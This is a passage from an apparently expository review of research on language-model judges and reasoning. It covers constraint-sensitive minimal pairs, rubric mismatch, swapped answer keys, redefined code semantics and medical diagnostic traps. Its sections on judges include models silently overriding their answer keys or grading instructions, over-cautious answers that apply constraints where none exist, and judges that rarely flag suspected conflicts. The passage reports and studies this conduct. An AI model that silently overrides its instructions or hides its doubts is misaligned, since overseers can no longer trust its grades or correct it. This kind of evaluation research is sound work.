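| **Human raters** | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

The usual test would have overstated the performance of all ten models by 4 to 11 points. It would also have ranked them differently, since Claude Opus 4.6 came first on constraint-present questions but fourth on the pairs.

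DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model to score above the human raters, but the difference is too small to mean much. The raters' score is also inflated, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions. At least four of the five raters had to agree on each version, so their selectivity could not have fallen below 0.6.

Omission remained a problem on questions like the original one. When something had to be present at the destination, the ten models chose the constraint-heavy action 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, but GPT-5.4 was right only 47% of the time. Only 16 scenarios were of this kind, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

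Selectivity penalises over-application and omission equally, which may be too harsh on a cautious adviser. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, but walking to the car wash without the car defeats the purpose of the trip. Even so, the human raters faced the same choices and were over-cautious only 10% of the time.

A judge that looks for exceptions everywhere could do as much harm as one that misses them, because it would mark down good answers to ordinary cases. It would still do well on a test made up entirely of exceptions, so a test of medical judges, for example, needs ordinary cases as well.

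### A rubric that names the constraint

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 as a judge on these questions. Researchers often tell a judge what a question is meant to test, and it is convenient to write one rubric for both versions of a pair. GPT-5.4 graded 480 of the ten models' answers under two different rubrics. The constraint was present for 360 of the answers and absent for 120. Each answer named one of two options, so a simple program could identify the correct ones.

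The neutral rubric gave only the question, the correct answer and the response, and with it the judge graded all 480 answers correctly. The other rubric also described the constraint, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle, and named the tempting option as a shortcut. With this rubric, the judge still graded all 360 answers to constraint-present questions correctly, but it graded only 25 of the 120 answers to constraint-absent questions correctly. It marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to those questions as wrong.

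These numbers imply that it also rejected all 24 wrong answers, so it rejected 119 of the 120 in total. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the known choices would be about 0.004, which is almost no better than chance.

This probably came from a mismatched rubric and had little to do with the judge's own common sense. The rubric included a constraint that the researchers had removed from the question, and it listed the correct option as a mistake. The judge applied the rubric without detecting the mismatch. Its output was limited to 16 tokens (short pieces of text), and a judge with room to reason might have caught the problem.

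GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option on 31% of constraint-absent questions when it took the test, but it graded all 120 of those answers correctly when given a neutral rubric and the correct answer. This is further evidence that a model's errors as a test-taker are a poor guide to its errors as a judge, although matching a labelled choice to an answer key is among the easiest grading tasks.

Free-form answers are a harder test. Two people regraded 300 of them that a Qwen3-32B judge had marked using HOB's rubric. They agreed with the judge almost as often as with each other (89.7% on average, with a kappa of 0.79, versus 92.0%, with a kappa of 0.84). Agreement with the judge was lowest where the constraint was absent, at 87% for one person and 75% for the other. The rubric for those answers correctly stated that the constraint was gone, so a mismatched rubric can't be the whole explanation.

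### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

In July 2026, Wu and colleagues used SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 impossible requests padded with irrelevant numbers, to investigate whether models that miss a constraint lack the relevant knowledge or fail to use it. One request is to calculate how many trips it would take to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, given the funnel's dimensions, the worker's walking pace and the cost of each trip. The right response is to point out that the sand would run through the funnel.

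The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, gave this kind of response 54.8% of the time, and the worst, MiniMax-M2.7, 8.8%. These figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues chose requests that models had already failed. They used four of the 12 models in selecting the requests, which could also distort the ranking.

The researchers then took cases in which a model had noticed the problem early but carried out the request anyway. They retested four models on these cases in three ways:

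- **A hint** that the task might be impossible. The share of cases in which the model now objected and stopped ranged from 60% for Claude 4.6 to 99% for GLM-5.1.
- **An outright warning** that the task contained an impossible premise. This share was between 90% and 99%.
- **The bare claim**, without the task or its numbers. Between 90% and 97% of the responses were now correct.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but that the framing of the task suppresses it. That is convincing for the cases they retested, but in those cases the model had already shown that it saw the problem. Many failures were of other kinds. DeepSeek-R1, for example, failed to avoid the trap on about 76% of the requests, but it noticed the problem early and still complied on only 16%. Missing knowledge could explain some of the remaining failures.

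### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

The right instructions might get a model to use knowledge it already has. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested several prompts on the car-wash question with Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each 20 times. With no instructions, the model never recommended driving. When the prompt gave it a role and details about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, it recommended driving six times.

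The model did much better with a prompt to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order, instead. This is the STAR method, which job applicants use in interviews. Its answer was to drive in 17 of 20 attempts. In all 17 it had described the task mainly in terms of the car, while in the three failures it had focused on the person.

The STAR instructions were much less effective inside a longer prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 tries with the short STAR prompt. Jo then tested a prompt from InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product. This prompt was over 60 lines long and included the same STAR instructions. With it, the model answered correctly in none of 20 tries with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

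Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may push the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, the model first recommended walking and then worked out that the car had to be there. But in the 20 tries that all failed, it never mentioned this requirement, so those failures can't be explained by sound reasoning that came too late. An early answer may have steered the reasoning, or something else in the long prompt may have been responsible. Jo also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so its perfect score may be due more to the newer model than to the method.

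Wu and colleagues raised GLM-5.1's score on SaliTrap from 25.9% to 57.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%, by telling the models to check first whether the tools and conditions made the task possible.

Neither Jo nor Wu and colleagues reported results on matched questions that lacked the constraint. A prompt that made a model answer "drive" to every question would have scored 100% in Jo's experiments, and one that made models more likely to flag problems with any request could have raised scores on SaliTrap.

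Li and colleagues could detect this kind of indiscriminate caution because they used minimal pairs. They tested three prompts on four models, making 12 comparisons planned in advance. The prompts told the model to think step by step, list the conditions for achieving the goal, or break the goal into steps or resources. Only one comparison showed a statistically reliable improvement, a gain of 0.041 in selectivity when DeepSeek-R1 broke the goal down. Six of the 12 estimates were negative.

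Listing conditions raised GPT-5.4's score on HOB from 65.8% to 74.8%, but on CORE-100 the same prompt raised pA by only 0.004 and pR by 0.049, so selectivity fell. A fourth prompt, which was not among the 12 comparisons, asked models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. It raised DeepSeek-R1's over-application by 31 points and cut its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53.

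These results are better evidence than Jo's or Wu and colleagues' about whether prompts make models respond to constraints, but they don't show that prompting is useless. The researchers used only one wording of each prompt, and CORE-100 asked for the answer on the first line. A model that doesn't reason privately beforehand would have had little chance to work through the steps before answering, and Jo suspects that answering before reasoning causes errors.

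Stating the constraint explicitly was a more reliable way to prevent omissions. Compared with adding an irrelevant clause of similar length, it raised accuracy on constraint-present questions by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for GPT-OSS-120B. It helped little with models that rarely missed the constraint. The prompt writer also has to know which constraint applies. A judge model given one that does not apply can make serious errors, as GPT-5.4 did when grading.

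### From errands to specialised fields

The original question became less useful once it spread online. In IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM scientist Marina Danilevsky says the example no longer works because "it's been learned". Her colleague Chris Hay says the failures typically came from smaller models or models with extended reasoning switched off.

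By July 2026, learning one famous example had not yet solved the wider problem. When Li and colleagues asked models whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models said to drive only 46% of the time on average. Minimal pairs reduce the benefit of memorising the answer, because a model that has only learned to say "drive" will get the gift-card version wrong.

CORE-100 gives models only two options, which limits what it can show about ordinary advice. Without that restriction, a model can ask what the user wants to do at the car wash, or recommend walking unless the car needs washing. A judge that must choose between pass and fail is closer to the CORE-100 setup, but the answers it assesses are usually longer and less tidy.

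The biggest difference between these errands and professional work is that people agree on which conditions apply to the errands. Li and colleagues removed scenarios whose constraint was debatable, including a medical one that was debatable because many urgent-care clinics treat simple fractures. No experts checked the remaining medical, legal and financial scenarios. Clinicians and lawyers often have to decide whether a condition applies at all, and CORE-100 leaves out cases where this is disputed.

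## When a judge's own knowledge contradicts the answer key or the rules

A judge can make mistakes even when its prompt states the right answer. If the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, there is a *knowledge conflict*, and the model has to rely more on one source than the other.

Suppose a German tenant receives notice to leave in February 2025 and objects by email. The German Civil Code required a signed letter until 1 January 2025, when an email became enough. A judge model that learned the old rule may be given an answer key that follows the new one.

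These conflicts can arise when a rule has changed recently. They can also arise when a rule is local, such as a tax threshold that differs between countries, because a model may have learned best the version that people write about most. Other rules hold only because somebody stipulated them, such as a contract term that makes Saturday a business day or an exam instruction to ignore transaction costs.

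The tenant example comes from *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), which tested models on 312 questions about German statutes that had changed. Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40% of the time on amendments made after its training data ended, and none of its answers had fully correct reasoning. When a retrieval system supplied provisions in force on the relevant date, the model reached the right outcome 83% of the time.

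Those failures from memory happened because the model could not have learned the new rule. *Asking For An Old Friend* also includes questions governed by earlier versions of a law. Claude Opus 4.5 got 35% of the simpler ones right from memory and about 80% with the right text, though it declined to answer 25 of the 113 from memory. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) found that models tended to apply newer law to cases governed by older law. Missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause of this error, because the same models did well when asked directly which statute a provision belonged to.

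These models were answering questions, and most of the improvement came from giving them the right text. An answer key should help a judge in the same way if the judge follows it.

### Swapping the answer key

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow the answer key they are given. They took about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and 452 from a fourth, and gave each a second, false answer key. They also prepared two candidate answers per question, one matching each key. A judge then graded both answers under both keys.

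One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original key is Shere Khan, the tiger, and the swapped key is Bing Russell, an American actor. A judge that follows the key should give these four grades:

| Answer key | Candidate's answer | Right grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Shere Khan** | Shere Khan | Correct |
| **Shere Khan** | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| **Bing Russell** | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
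| **Bing Russell** | Bing Russell | Correct |

The main measure is the difference in the judge's accuracy under the two keys:

accuracy gap = (accuracy with original keys) − (accuracy with swapped keys)

On the Mowgli question, GPT-4o marked the Bing Russell answer incorrect even though it matched the swapped key. It explained that the answer should have been Shere Khan. If it graded the other three combinations correctly, its accuracy on this question was 100% with the original key and 50% with the swapped one.

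The gap would be zero for a judge that always followed the key and 100 points for a judge that ignored the key and graded by the truth, because the latter would get both grades wrong under every swapped key. A gap of about 50 is harder to interpret because the judge may be either failing both candidates under the swapped key or passing both.

### Two ways to get the grade wrong

The largest gaps were on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the researchers used *random swaps*. These replace the key with another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as one person's name with another's. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The results under the swapped key show what kind of mistake each judge made:

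| Judge | Accuracy gap (points) | Passed answers matching the swapped key | Failed the true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 48.7 | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| **Qwen-3-30B** | 49.3 | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 59.8 | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| **Qwen-3-4B, thinking** | 40.0 | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| **Qwen-3-30B, thinking** | 13.8 | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| **GPT-5** | 2.3 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

A perfect judge would score 100% in both of the last two columns. GPT-4o failed most answers of both kinds, as if an answer had to both match the key and be true. The small thinking model, Qwen-3-4B, passed most answers of both kinds, as if either were enough. The accuracy gap does not distinguish between these errors, but they have opposite effects. A judge like GPT-4o would mark down a system that had learned an unfamiliar new rule, while one like Qwen-3-4B would also accept answers based on the old rule.

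Lee and colleagues also tried *plausible swaps*, which are false keys that someone might honestly believe. In one, Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. With these swaps, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ was 22.0 points, less than half the previous gap. An amended legal rule is more like a plausible swap than a swap like Bing Russell in *The Jungle Book*, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide for law.

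The judges' resistance also seemed to grow with their knowledge of the subject. Gaps were larger when the swapped key named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. This is mildly reassuring for rules that are often revised. A rule that stood for decades and then changed last year could be harder for a judge, but the researchers did not test this.

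How much a model relies on its own knowledge can also depend on whether the prompt names a subject or shows it. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models that read images a false statement about a painting, such as the wrong artist. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered with the artist it remembered 4% of the time when the prompt named the painting and 52% when the prompt showed it. These models were not grading, but the result is a reason for caution about judges that compare a written key with a scan or a chart.

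### Is the judge's own belief to blame?

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the judges were simply bad at handling unusual keys. They found questions that a judge itself had answered differently from the original key, and used the judge's own answer as the swapped key. The accuracy gap nearly vanished. The judges could apply a swapped key well when it matched their own answers, which supports the view that conflict with their beliefs caused the earlier failures.

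The result also suggests a limit to that explanation. On these questions, the *original* key contradicted the judge's answer. If judges overrode the key whenever they disagreed with it, accuracy should have been clearly lower with the original key than with the swapped one, but accuracy was nearly identical with both.

One possible reason is that the judges held these beliefs weakly, since most concerned questions the judges had got wrong. Some of the disagreements were also slight. For example, the original key for a word meaning the separation of church and state was "separationism", and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism". Judges might override a key only when they are confident or when the key looks absurd.

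Overrides also seem uncommon when nobody has tampered with the keys. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), the researchers checked 30 grades from Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error, in which the judge ignored the key and used its own knowledge. The question, "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", was meant to ask who played the girl in the 2003 film. The candidate answered that the boy and girl have no names, which is a reasonable answer to a badly worded question. Thirty grades are too few to estimate a rate, and general-knowledge questions probably produce fewer such conflicts than questions about recent law.

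### More capable judges

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists as models become more capable. Their results support this only for increases in model size. On SciQ with random swaps, the gap for the Qwen-2.5 models rose from 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 57.6 at 72 billion. For Llama 3.1, it fell from 48.0 at 8 billion to 41.1 at 70 billion.

But size is only one part of capability, and the conclusion does not fit the strongest judge they tested. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points across all four datasets and both kinds of swap. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on SciQ without thinking and 13.8 with it. Thinking helped the 4-billion-parameter version much less, reducing its loss from 44.3 points to 40.0. The thinking and non-thinking versions are separately trained models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Still, these results suggest the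 problem was shrinking fast by August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.

Asking an older model to reason made the problem worse on SciQ. A chain-of-thought prompt, which tells the judge to write out its reasoning before the grade, raised GPT-4o's gap under random swaps from 48.7 to 66.2 points. A judge that failed every answer under the swapped keys could not have a gap above 50, so GPT-4o must have passed at least 32% of the true answers with the prompt, compared with 14.5% without it. Reasoning apparently gave it more opportunity to recall the true answer and grade by that.

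The same prompt reduced the gap under plausible swaps on all four datasets, and under random swaps on PopQA, a set of questions about people and other entities. Telling GPT-4o to grade only by the key and ignore outside knowledge helped more consistently, but still left a gap of 34.1 points on SciQ under random swaps.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) are more pessimistic, suggesting in *Task Matters* that frontier models may make the problem worse. However, their only test of a judge used GPT-4o on 50 answers. Its average kappa with two human graders was 0.79, while the humans' kappa with each other was 0.90. That difference amounts to only three or four grades.

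In one of the disagreements, the judge clearly overrode its instructions. The question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the key was "Yes". The candidate's answer agreed but recommended sandpaper and motor oil, which it had copied from a deliberately absurd passage. The prompt told GPT-4o not to fact-check and to accept false details if the main answer was right, but GPT-4o failed the answer because the advice was dangerous. The researchers had asked only whether the answer matched the key, though most people would want a medical judge to object to such advice.

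The claim about frontier models is based on GPT-5.2, which answered questions in this study but did not grade any answers. Sun and colleagues give two reasons for concern. The first is that GPT-5.2 had firm, consistent beliefs on more questions than the other models, so an answer key could contradict it more often. That doesn't show that the model handles such conflicts badly.

When GPT-5.2 had to ignore a passage and answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% if the passage agreed with its belief but 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted it. The model followed the passage when it should have trusted its memory. A judge with that tendency would follow a false key too readily, which is the opposite of GPT-4o's mistake.

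In *Task Matters*, when GPT-5.2 had to answer only from a passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its belief than if the passage agreed with that belief. The model's memory seems to have interfered with its reading. The paper describes this as the largest drop among the six models, but its detailed results show a 46-point drop for the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B.

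The 31-point fall is a good reason to test newer judges with surprising keys. But the swapped-key experiment is stronger evidence about grading, because GPT-5 actually graded answers in it. GPT-5 almost always followed the key.

### Following a key and questioning it

Lee and colleagues argue that a judge's job in this kind of grading is to apply the key it receives, even when the key contradicts the judge's own knowledge. On this view, a judge is at fault if it refuses to accept a key that gives Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy. That may seem unfair, because real answer keys contain mistakes and a judge that accepts any key will repeat them.

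That reply is right about the task, and the objection also fails to excuse GPT-4o's grading. A judge that rejected the false key in favour of the truth would have passed the true answers, but GPT-4o failed 85.5% of them on SciQ with random swaps. Its grades were therefore wrong by the key and, in most cases, by the facts. The absurdity of false keys can't explain why GPT-4o still lost 22 points when the keys were plausible.

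A judge that suspects the key is wrong can still grade by it and add a note so that a person can check. If it silently overrides the key instead, someone reading the grade can't tell that the judge suspected a mistake or that it ignored its instructions. A judge with outdated knowledge would also override a correct key this way. The judges in the swapped-key experiment could not add a note, because the prompt allowed only "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted".

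Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, gave newer judges a way to report a conflict. The judges had to spot answers that cited an internet technical standard after a newer one had replaced it. They saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. In some versions they also saw a record of whether the cited document was still in force, but the researchers had removed half of the 48 replacements from this record. It therefore wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as current. The judges spotted this many of the 24 outdated citations:

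| Judge | No record | Faulty record | Faulty record, with a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| **Gemma 4 26B** | 13 | 0 | 5 |

With no record, Gemini worked out nearly all the replacements from the documents. When the record contradicted the documents, Gemini followed the record almost every time. The conflict was between two parts of the prompt, so this experiment doesn't measure how judges weigh a key against their own knowledge. But Gemini deferred too much, as GPT-5.4 did when it applied a mismatched rubric to the car-wash questions. For newer judges, excessive deference may now be a bigger risk than overriding the key.

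With the warning, three of the judges again caught most of what they had started to miss, but the warning also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 flagged none of 48 older documents that were still in force without the warning, and eight with it. It seems to have gone back to relying on the documents alone instead of using the record when it was reliable.

The researchers then added a code for reporting conflicts between the record and the evidence. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, so it had detected many of the conflicts that it had not reported before. GPT-5.5 used the code twice, Gemma three times and Claude never. An option to flag a suspect source is useful, but these results suggest that most judges won't use it reliably just because it is there.

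### Rules that change what familiar symbols mean

Sometimes a judge has only rules and no answer key, and must work out what follows from the rules, as when checking a calculation against a contract's definitions. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between a model's own knowledge and the rules using computer programs, where the rules are exact and every program has one correct result.

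Researchers gave 11 models short programs in a simple language based on C, together with formal rules for what each symbol does. In one version, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + meant subtract, < meant greater than, and 2 + 2 was 0. In another, the rules kept the usual operations but wrote them in characters from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script that models have rarely seen.

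The unfamiliar characters are a useful control. Both versions require a model to follow the rules in its prompt, but only the swapped symbols conflict with a meaning that it has already learned. The models predicted the final values of a program's variables correctly this often:

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B, step by step** | 77% | 2% | 48% |
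| **QwQ 32B** | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| **o3-mini** | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 99% | 98% | 100% |

QwQ lost 12 points with unfamiliar characters and 91 with swapped meanings, so most of its difficulty came from the symbols' old meanings. An inability to read the rules probably doesn't explain the losses, since in a separate test most of the models matched formal rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, even when the meanings were swapped.

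Step-by-step reasoning again failed to help with the conflict. It raised Llama's score with the usual meanings from 25% to 77%, but with swapped meanings the score fell from 5% to 2%. The model got better at running programs but apparently still ran them by the ordinary rules.

The scores depended heavily on how the rules were written. The results above come from rules that describe each small step of a calculation. When Thimmaiah and colleagues used a more compact notation, QwQ's score with swapped meanings rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%. A model's score in one notation is therefore weak evidence of how strongly it favours the usual meanings.

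In one of the researchers' two more detailed tasks, models listed the rules that applied to a piece of code whose variables kept their values until the last step. With the compact notation, o3-mini scored 93% with the usual meanings, 65% with swapped ones and 84% with unfamiliar characters, so the conflict affected o3-mini even on this more limited task. Gemini scored at least 90% in every version.

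The other task was to write out every rule and every intermediate value for a whole program. Only four models got any program completely right. The best score was 35%, which Gemini reached with swapped meanings; it scored 32% with the usual ones. The usual meanings can't be the main difficulty in this task, since models struggled to keep a long record free of errors under any rules.

Length was a problem for Gemini on the first task too. On machine-generated programs, typically about 800 lines long, it scored 69% with the usual meanings, 47% with unfamiliar characters and 39% with swapped meanings. Unfamiliar characters alone lowered the score by 22 points, so most of the 30-point fall came from working with new notation at length, and only about 8 points were specific to the conflict. With the compact notation, it scored 69%, 49% and 26%, and the conflict accounted for about half of the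 fall.

These models were running programs, not grading them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer among the strongest models. But a judge that has to recalculate a long answer under unusual definitions faces much the same task. A short test might show that the judge understands the definitions, but not that it will keep using them several pages later.

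## Medical and economic judgements where the usual pattern is wrong

Doctors and economists often have to notice that one detail makes the usual conclusion wrong, because no written rule covers the exception. Researchers have tested whether models notice such details by asking them to diagnose patients or predict a policy's effects. These experiments did not ask models to grade answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about LLM judges.

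### Familiar cues in clinical questions

The *Einstellung effect* (roughly "mental set" in German) is the tendency to persist with a familiar solution when the details of the case call for another. The psychologist Abraham Luchins described it in people in 1942. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions meant to provoke it in language models.

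One question describes a patient who takes a blood thinner but has no brain. Taking a blood thinner usually suggests bleeding in the brain, which is impossible here. On a question of this kind, GPT-4o still argued for a possible bleed because the patient's brain-wave recording was abnormal. Other questions describe a patient whose laboratory value is just past the usual treatment threshold, but to whom that threshold doesn't apply. About half the questions include the option of asking for more information.

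Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models, from around the end of 2024, did worse. DeepSeek-R1 scored 52% and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. Missing knowledge probably wasn't the main reason, since Kim and colleagues kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a medical graduate could reasonably answer it. But some errors did involve false beliefs. When a question made it impossible to measure blood pressure the usual way, o1 recommended using a special forehead cuff, which doesn't exist.

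It is harder to show that familiar cues caused the errors. The questions have no matched versions in which the familiar answer is right, so a model might have failed simply because the situations were strange. Kim and colleagues acknowledge they have not yet validated the questions as a measure of the Einstellung effect.

On 20 of the questions, most of the five physicians gave the wrong answer. Their combined accuracy was 36% on those questions and 73% on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on the same 20, almost exactly its overall score, so the questions that were hard for the physicians were not especially hard for the model.

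### Changing one finding in a patient's history

A better test uses minimal pairs, like those for the car wash. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,383 pairs of patient histories covering 49 diseases. The first history in each pair, the *control case*, is an ordinary presentation of one disease. The second, the *trap case*, is nearly identical but replaces the finding that distinguishes this disease from the closest alternative, so the alternative becomes the correct diagnosis.

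In one pair of cases, the patient is a 22-year-old man who smokes and has sudden, stabbing chest pain, a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen. A relative once had a collapsed lung. In the control case, the patient has had one too, and the right diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the trap case, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, and the right diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lungs. The baseline model diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

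The histories come from a medical dataset, DDXPlus. A language model rewrote each one using the dataset's lists of symptoms, and a committee of three models checked the result. Four board-certified physicians then reviewed 1,500 of the pairs, checking, among other things, that they were plausible, that the diagnoses were appropriate and that the edits were small. They judged that 96.1% met the standard, with a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.79. This is good evidence that the pairs make medical sense, but it doesn't show how many of the traps a physician would avoid when diagnosing the patients without being told the answers.

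The main measure counts only pairs in which the model got the control case right:

bias trap rate = (trap cases given the old diagnosis) / (control cases diagnosed correctly)

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the control cases correctly. In 51.9% of the pairs where it did so, it fell into the trap by giving the same diagnosis for the trap case. It diagnosed the trap case correctly in about 29% of these pairs, and in the remaining 19% it gave a third diagnosis that was wrong for a different reason.

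The same calculation for other models gives these results, with the last three columns as shares of the control cases that the model got right:

| Model | Control cases right | Fell into the trap | Right on the trap case | Third diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| **MedGemma 27B** | 41% | 54% | 29% | 18% |
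| **Baichuan-M2 32B** | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| **Lingshu-7B** | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |

The last three models were trained specifically for medicine and did no better than the general ones. Lingshu-7B has the lowest trap rate in the study, but only because it so often gave a third diagnosis.

### Disease frequency or neglected evidence

Chen and colleagues blame strong "statistical priors". They used only cases in which the dataset gave the true diagnosis and its leading alternative almost the same probability, with a gap of less than 0.5%, so it is doubtful that these priors are a preference for common diseases over rare ones.

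The effect of this choice is easiest to see on a logarithmic scale, where separate pieces of evidence add up. Treating the changed finding as independent of the rest of the history:

log-odds of the old diagnosis = (disease frequency and shared details) + (the finding that changes)

In the control case, the two diagnoses are about equally probable, so the total is about zero. The changing finding favours the old diagnosis, so its term is positive. The first term must then be negative, which means that disease frequency and the shared details together already favour the rival. The trap case replaces the changing finding with one that also favours the rival. On the dataset's own probabilities, even a reasoner who ignored the new finding should lean towards the right answer.

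The models' answers evidently did not reflect those probabilities. The models may have estimated differently how common the diseases are, or misjudged the rest of the history. In the example, the trap case still describes sudden pain in a young man with a family history of collapsed lungs. A model that gave these details too much weight, and the patient's own blood clot too little, would make the observed mistake even without any estimate of which disease is more common.

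GPT-5's explanations partly support this second account. In nearly two thirds of its errors, GPT-5 mentioned the decisive finding but still reached the wrong conclusion. It hardly analysed the finding in 43% of the errors and explained it away in 22%. In the remaining errors, just over 35%, it never mentioned the finding. A separate run of GPT-5 classified the errors, and human experts agreed closely with it on the sample they checked.

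Some evidence also supports disease frequency as an explanation. Pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection were among the diseases with the highest trap rates, and their symptoms overlap with those of common conditions such as flu and anxiety. A clearer test would compare pairs that change from a common disease to a rare one with pairs that change the other way. A preference for common diseases should cause errors mainly in the first kind, while ignoring the changed finding should cause errors in both.

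Missing knowledge seems to be the weakest explanation. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 formed the committee that checked the trap cases. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of them agreed that the trap case pointed to the new diagnosis, yet these same models seldom reached that diagnosis themselves. Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap between checking an answer and producing one. The committee may also have been too ready to accept a plausible suggestion, as the judges were in Cai and colleagues' experiment.

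Making a model examine the evidence explicitly helped a little. Chen and colleagues built a system around Qwen3-32B that lists which findings are present or absent, looks up what separates the candidate diseases, and checks what each disease should have produced. Among pairs where it diagnosed the control case correctly, the share where it also diagnosed the trap case correctly rose from 29% to 36%. Adding a memory built from training cases greatly improved its accuracy on the control cases, but this share stayed about the same, at 35%.

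### The claim that stronger models are easier to trap

Chen and colleagues argue that the best models learn the usual patterns so well that they filter out contrary evidence, a conclusion they summarise as "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". Among the ten general models in the study, those that got more control cases right tended to have higher trap rates, with a correlation of about 0.76, or 0.60 without Gemini 2.5 Pro.

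However, a higher trap rate does not necessarily mean more errors. GPT-5's trap rate was 9 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but both models gave the correct new diagnosis 29% of the time after solving the control case. The entire difference arose because Claude more often gave a third diagnosis, which the trap rate does not count. A stronger model seems better at narrowing a case down to the two diseases that fit it, so a larger share of its errors count towards the trap rate.

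GPT-5 also got both cases right in 15.8% of all pairs, more than any other model working without a special system around it. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only strong model that fits the claim well, since it was clearly worse than its peers at finding the new diagnosis. One model is weak support for a general rule, and the newest models in the study date from 2025.

### Policies with surprising effects

Economics also has well-known exceptions. When some daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because the fine turned a moral duty into a service they could pay for. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 published policy findings, some of them surprising like this one.

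He sorted the findings into obvious, ambiguous and counter-intuitive ones, according to what an informed layperson would expect. Three other people then rated them, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.32, so they often disagreed about what was intuitive. He gave the models each case ten times under each of five prompts, for 8,000 trials in all. In 26 cases, the models had to say whether the policy had increased the outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. The other 14 were yes-or-no questions, which the models answered almost perfectly.

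The main finding concerns step-by-step reasoning. On obvious cases, asking for it multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 17.3. The benefit on counter-intuitive cases was smaller by a factor of 0.278:

17.3 × 0.278 ≈ 4.8

Reasoning improved accuracy less when the finding was counter-intuitive. On the eight counter-intuitive cases with three options, accuracy rose from 70% to 84%. On the other 18, the overall averages imply a rise from about 73% to 97%. According to He, this is because the first step of the reasoning starts from the intuitive answer and the later steps only partly overcome it.

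The answers given without reasoning don't fit this explanation well. A model that answered by intuition should do much better on obvious cases than on counter-intuitive ones when it answers without reasoning, but here the difference was about 3 points. Averaged over all five prompts, accuracy was 68% on the obvious cases and 69% on the counter-intuitive ones.

Two of the eight counter-intuitive cases also lower the average considerably. The models averaged 39% on the daycare fines and 38% on laws that let people carry concealed handguns, which He's source found to increase violent crime. The other six must then have averaged about 79%, well above the average for the obvious cases. He acknowledges that researchers still debate the effect of the handgun laws, so some answers marked wrong may reflect expert disagreement more than a faulty expectation.

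The models differed far more from one another than the categories did:

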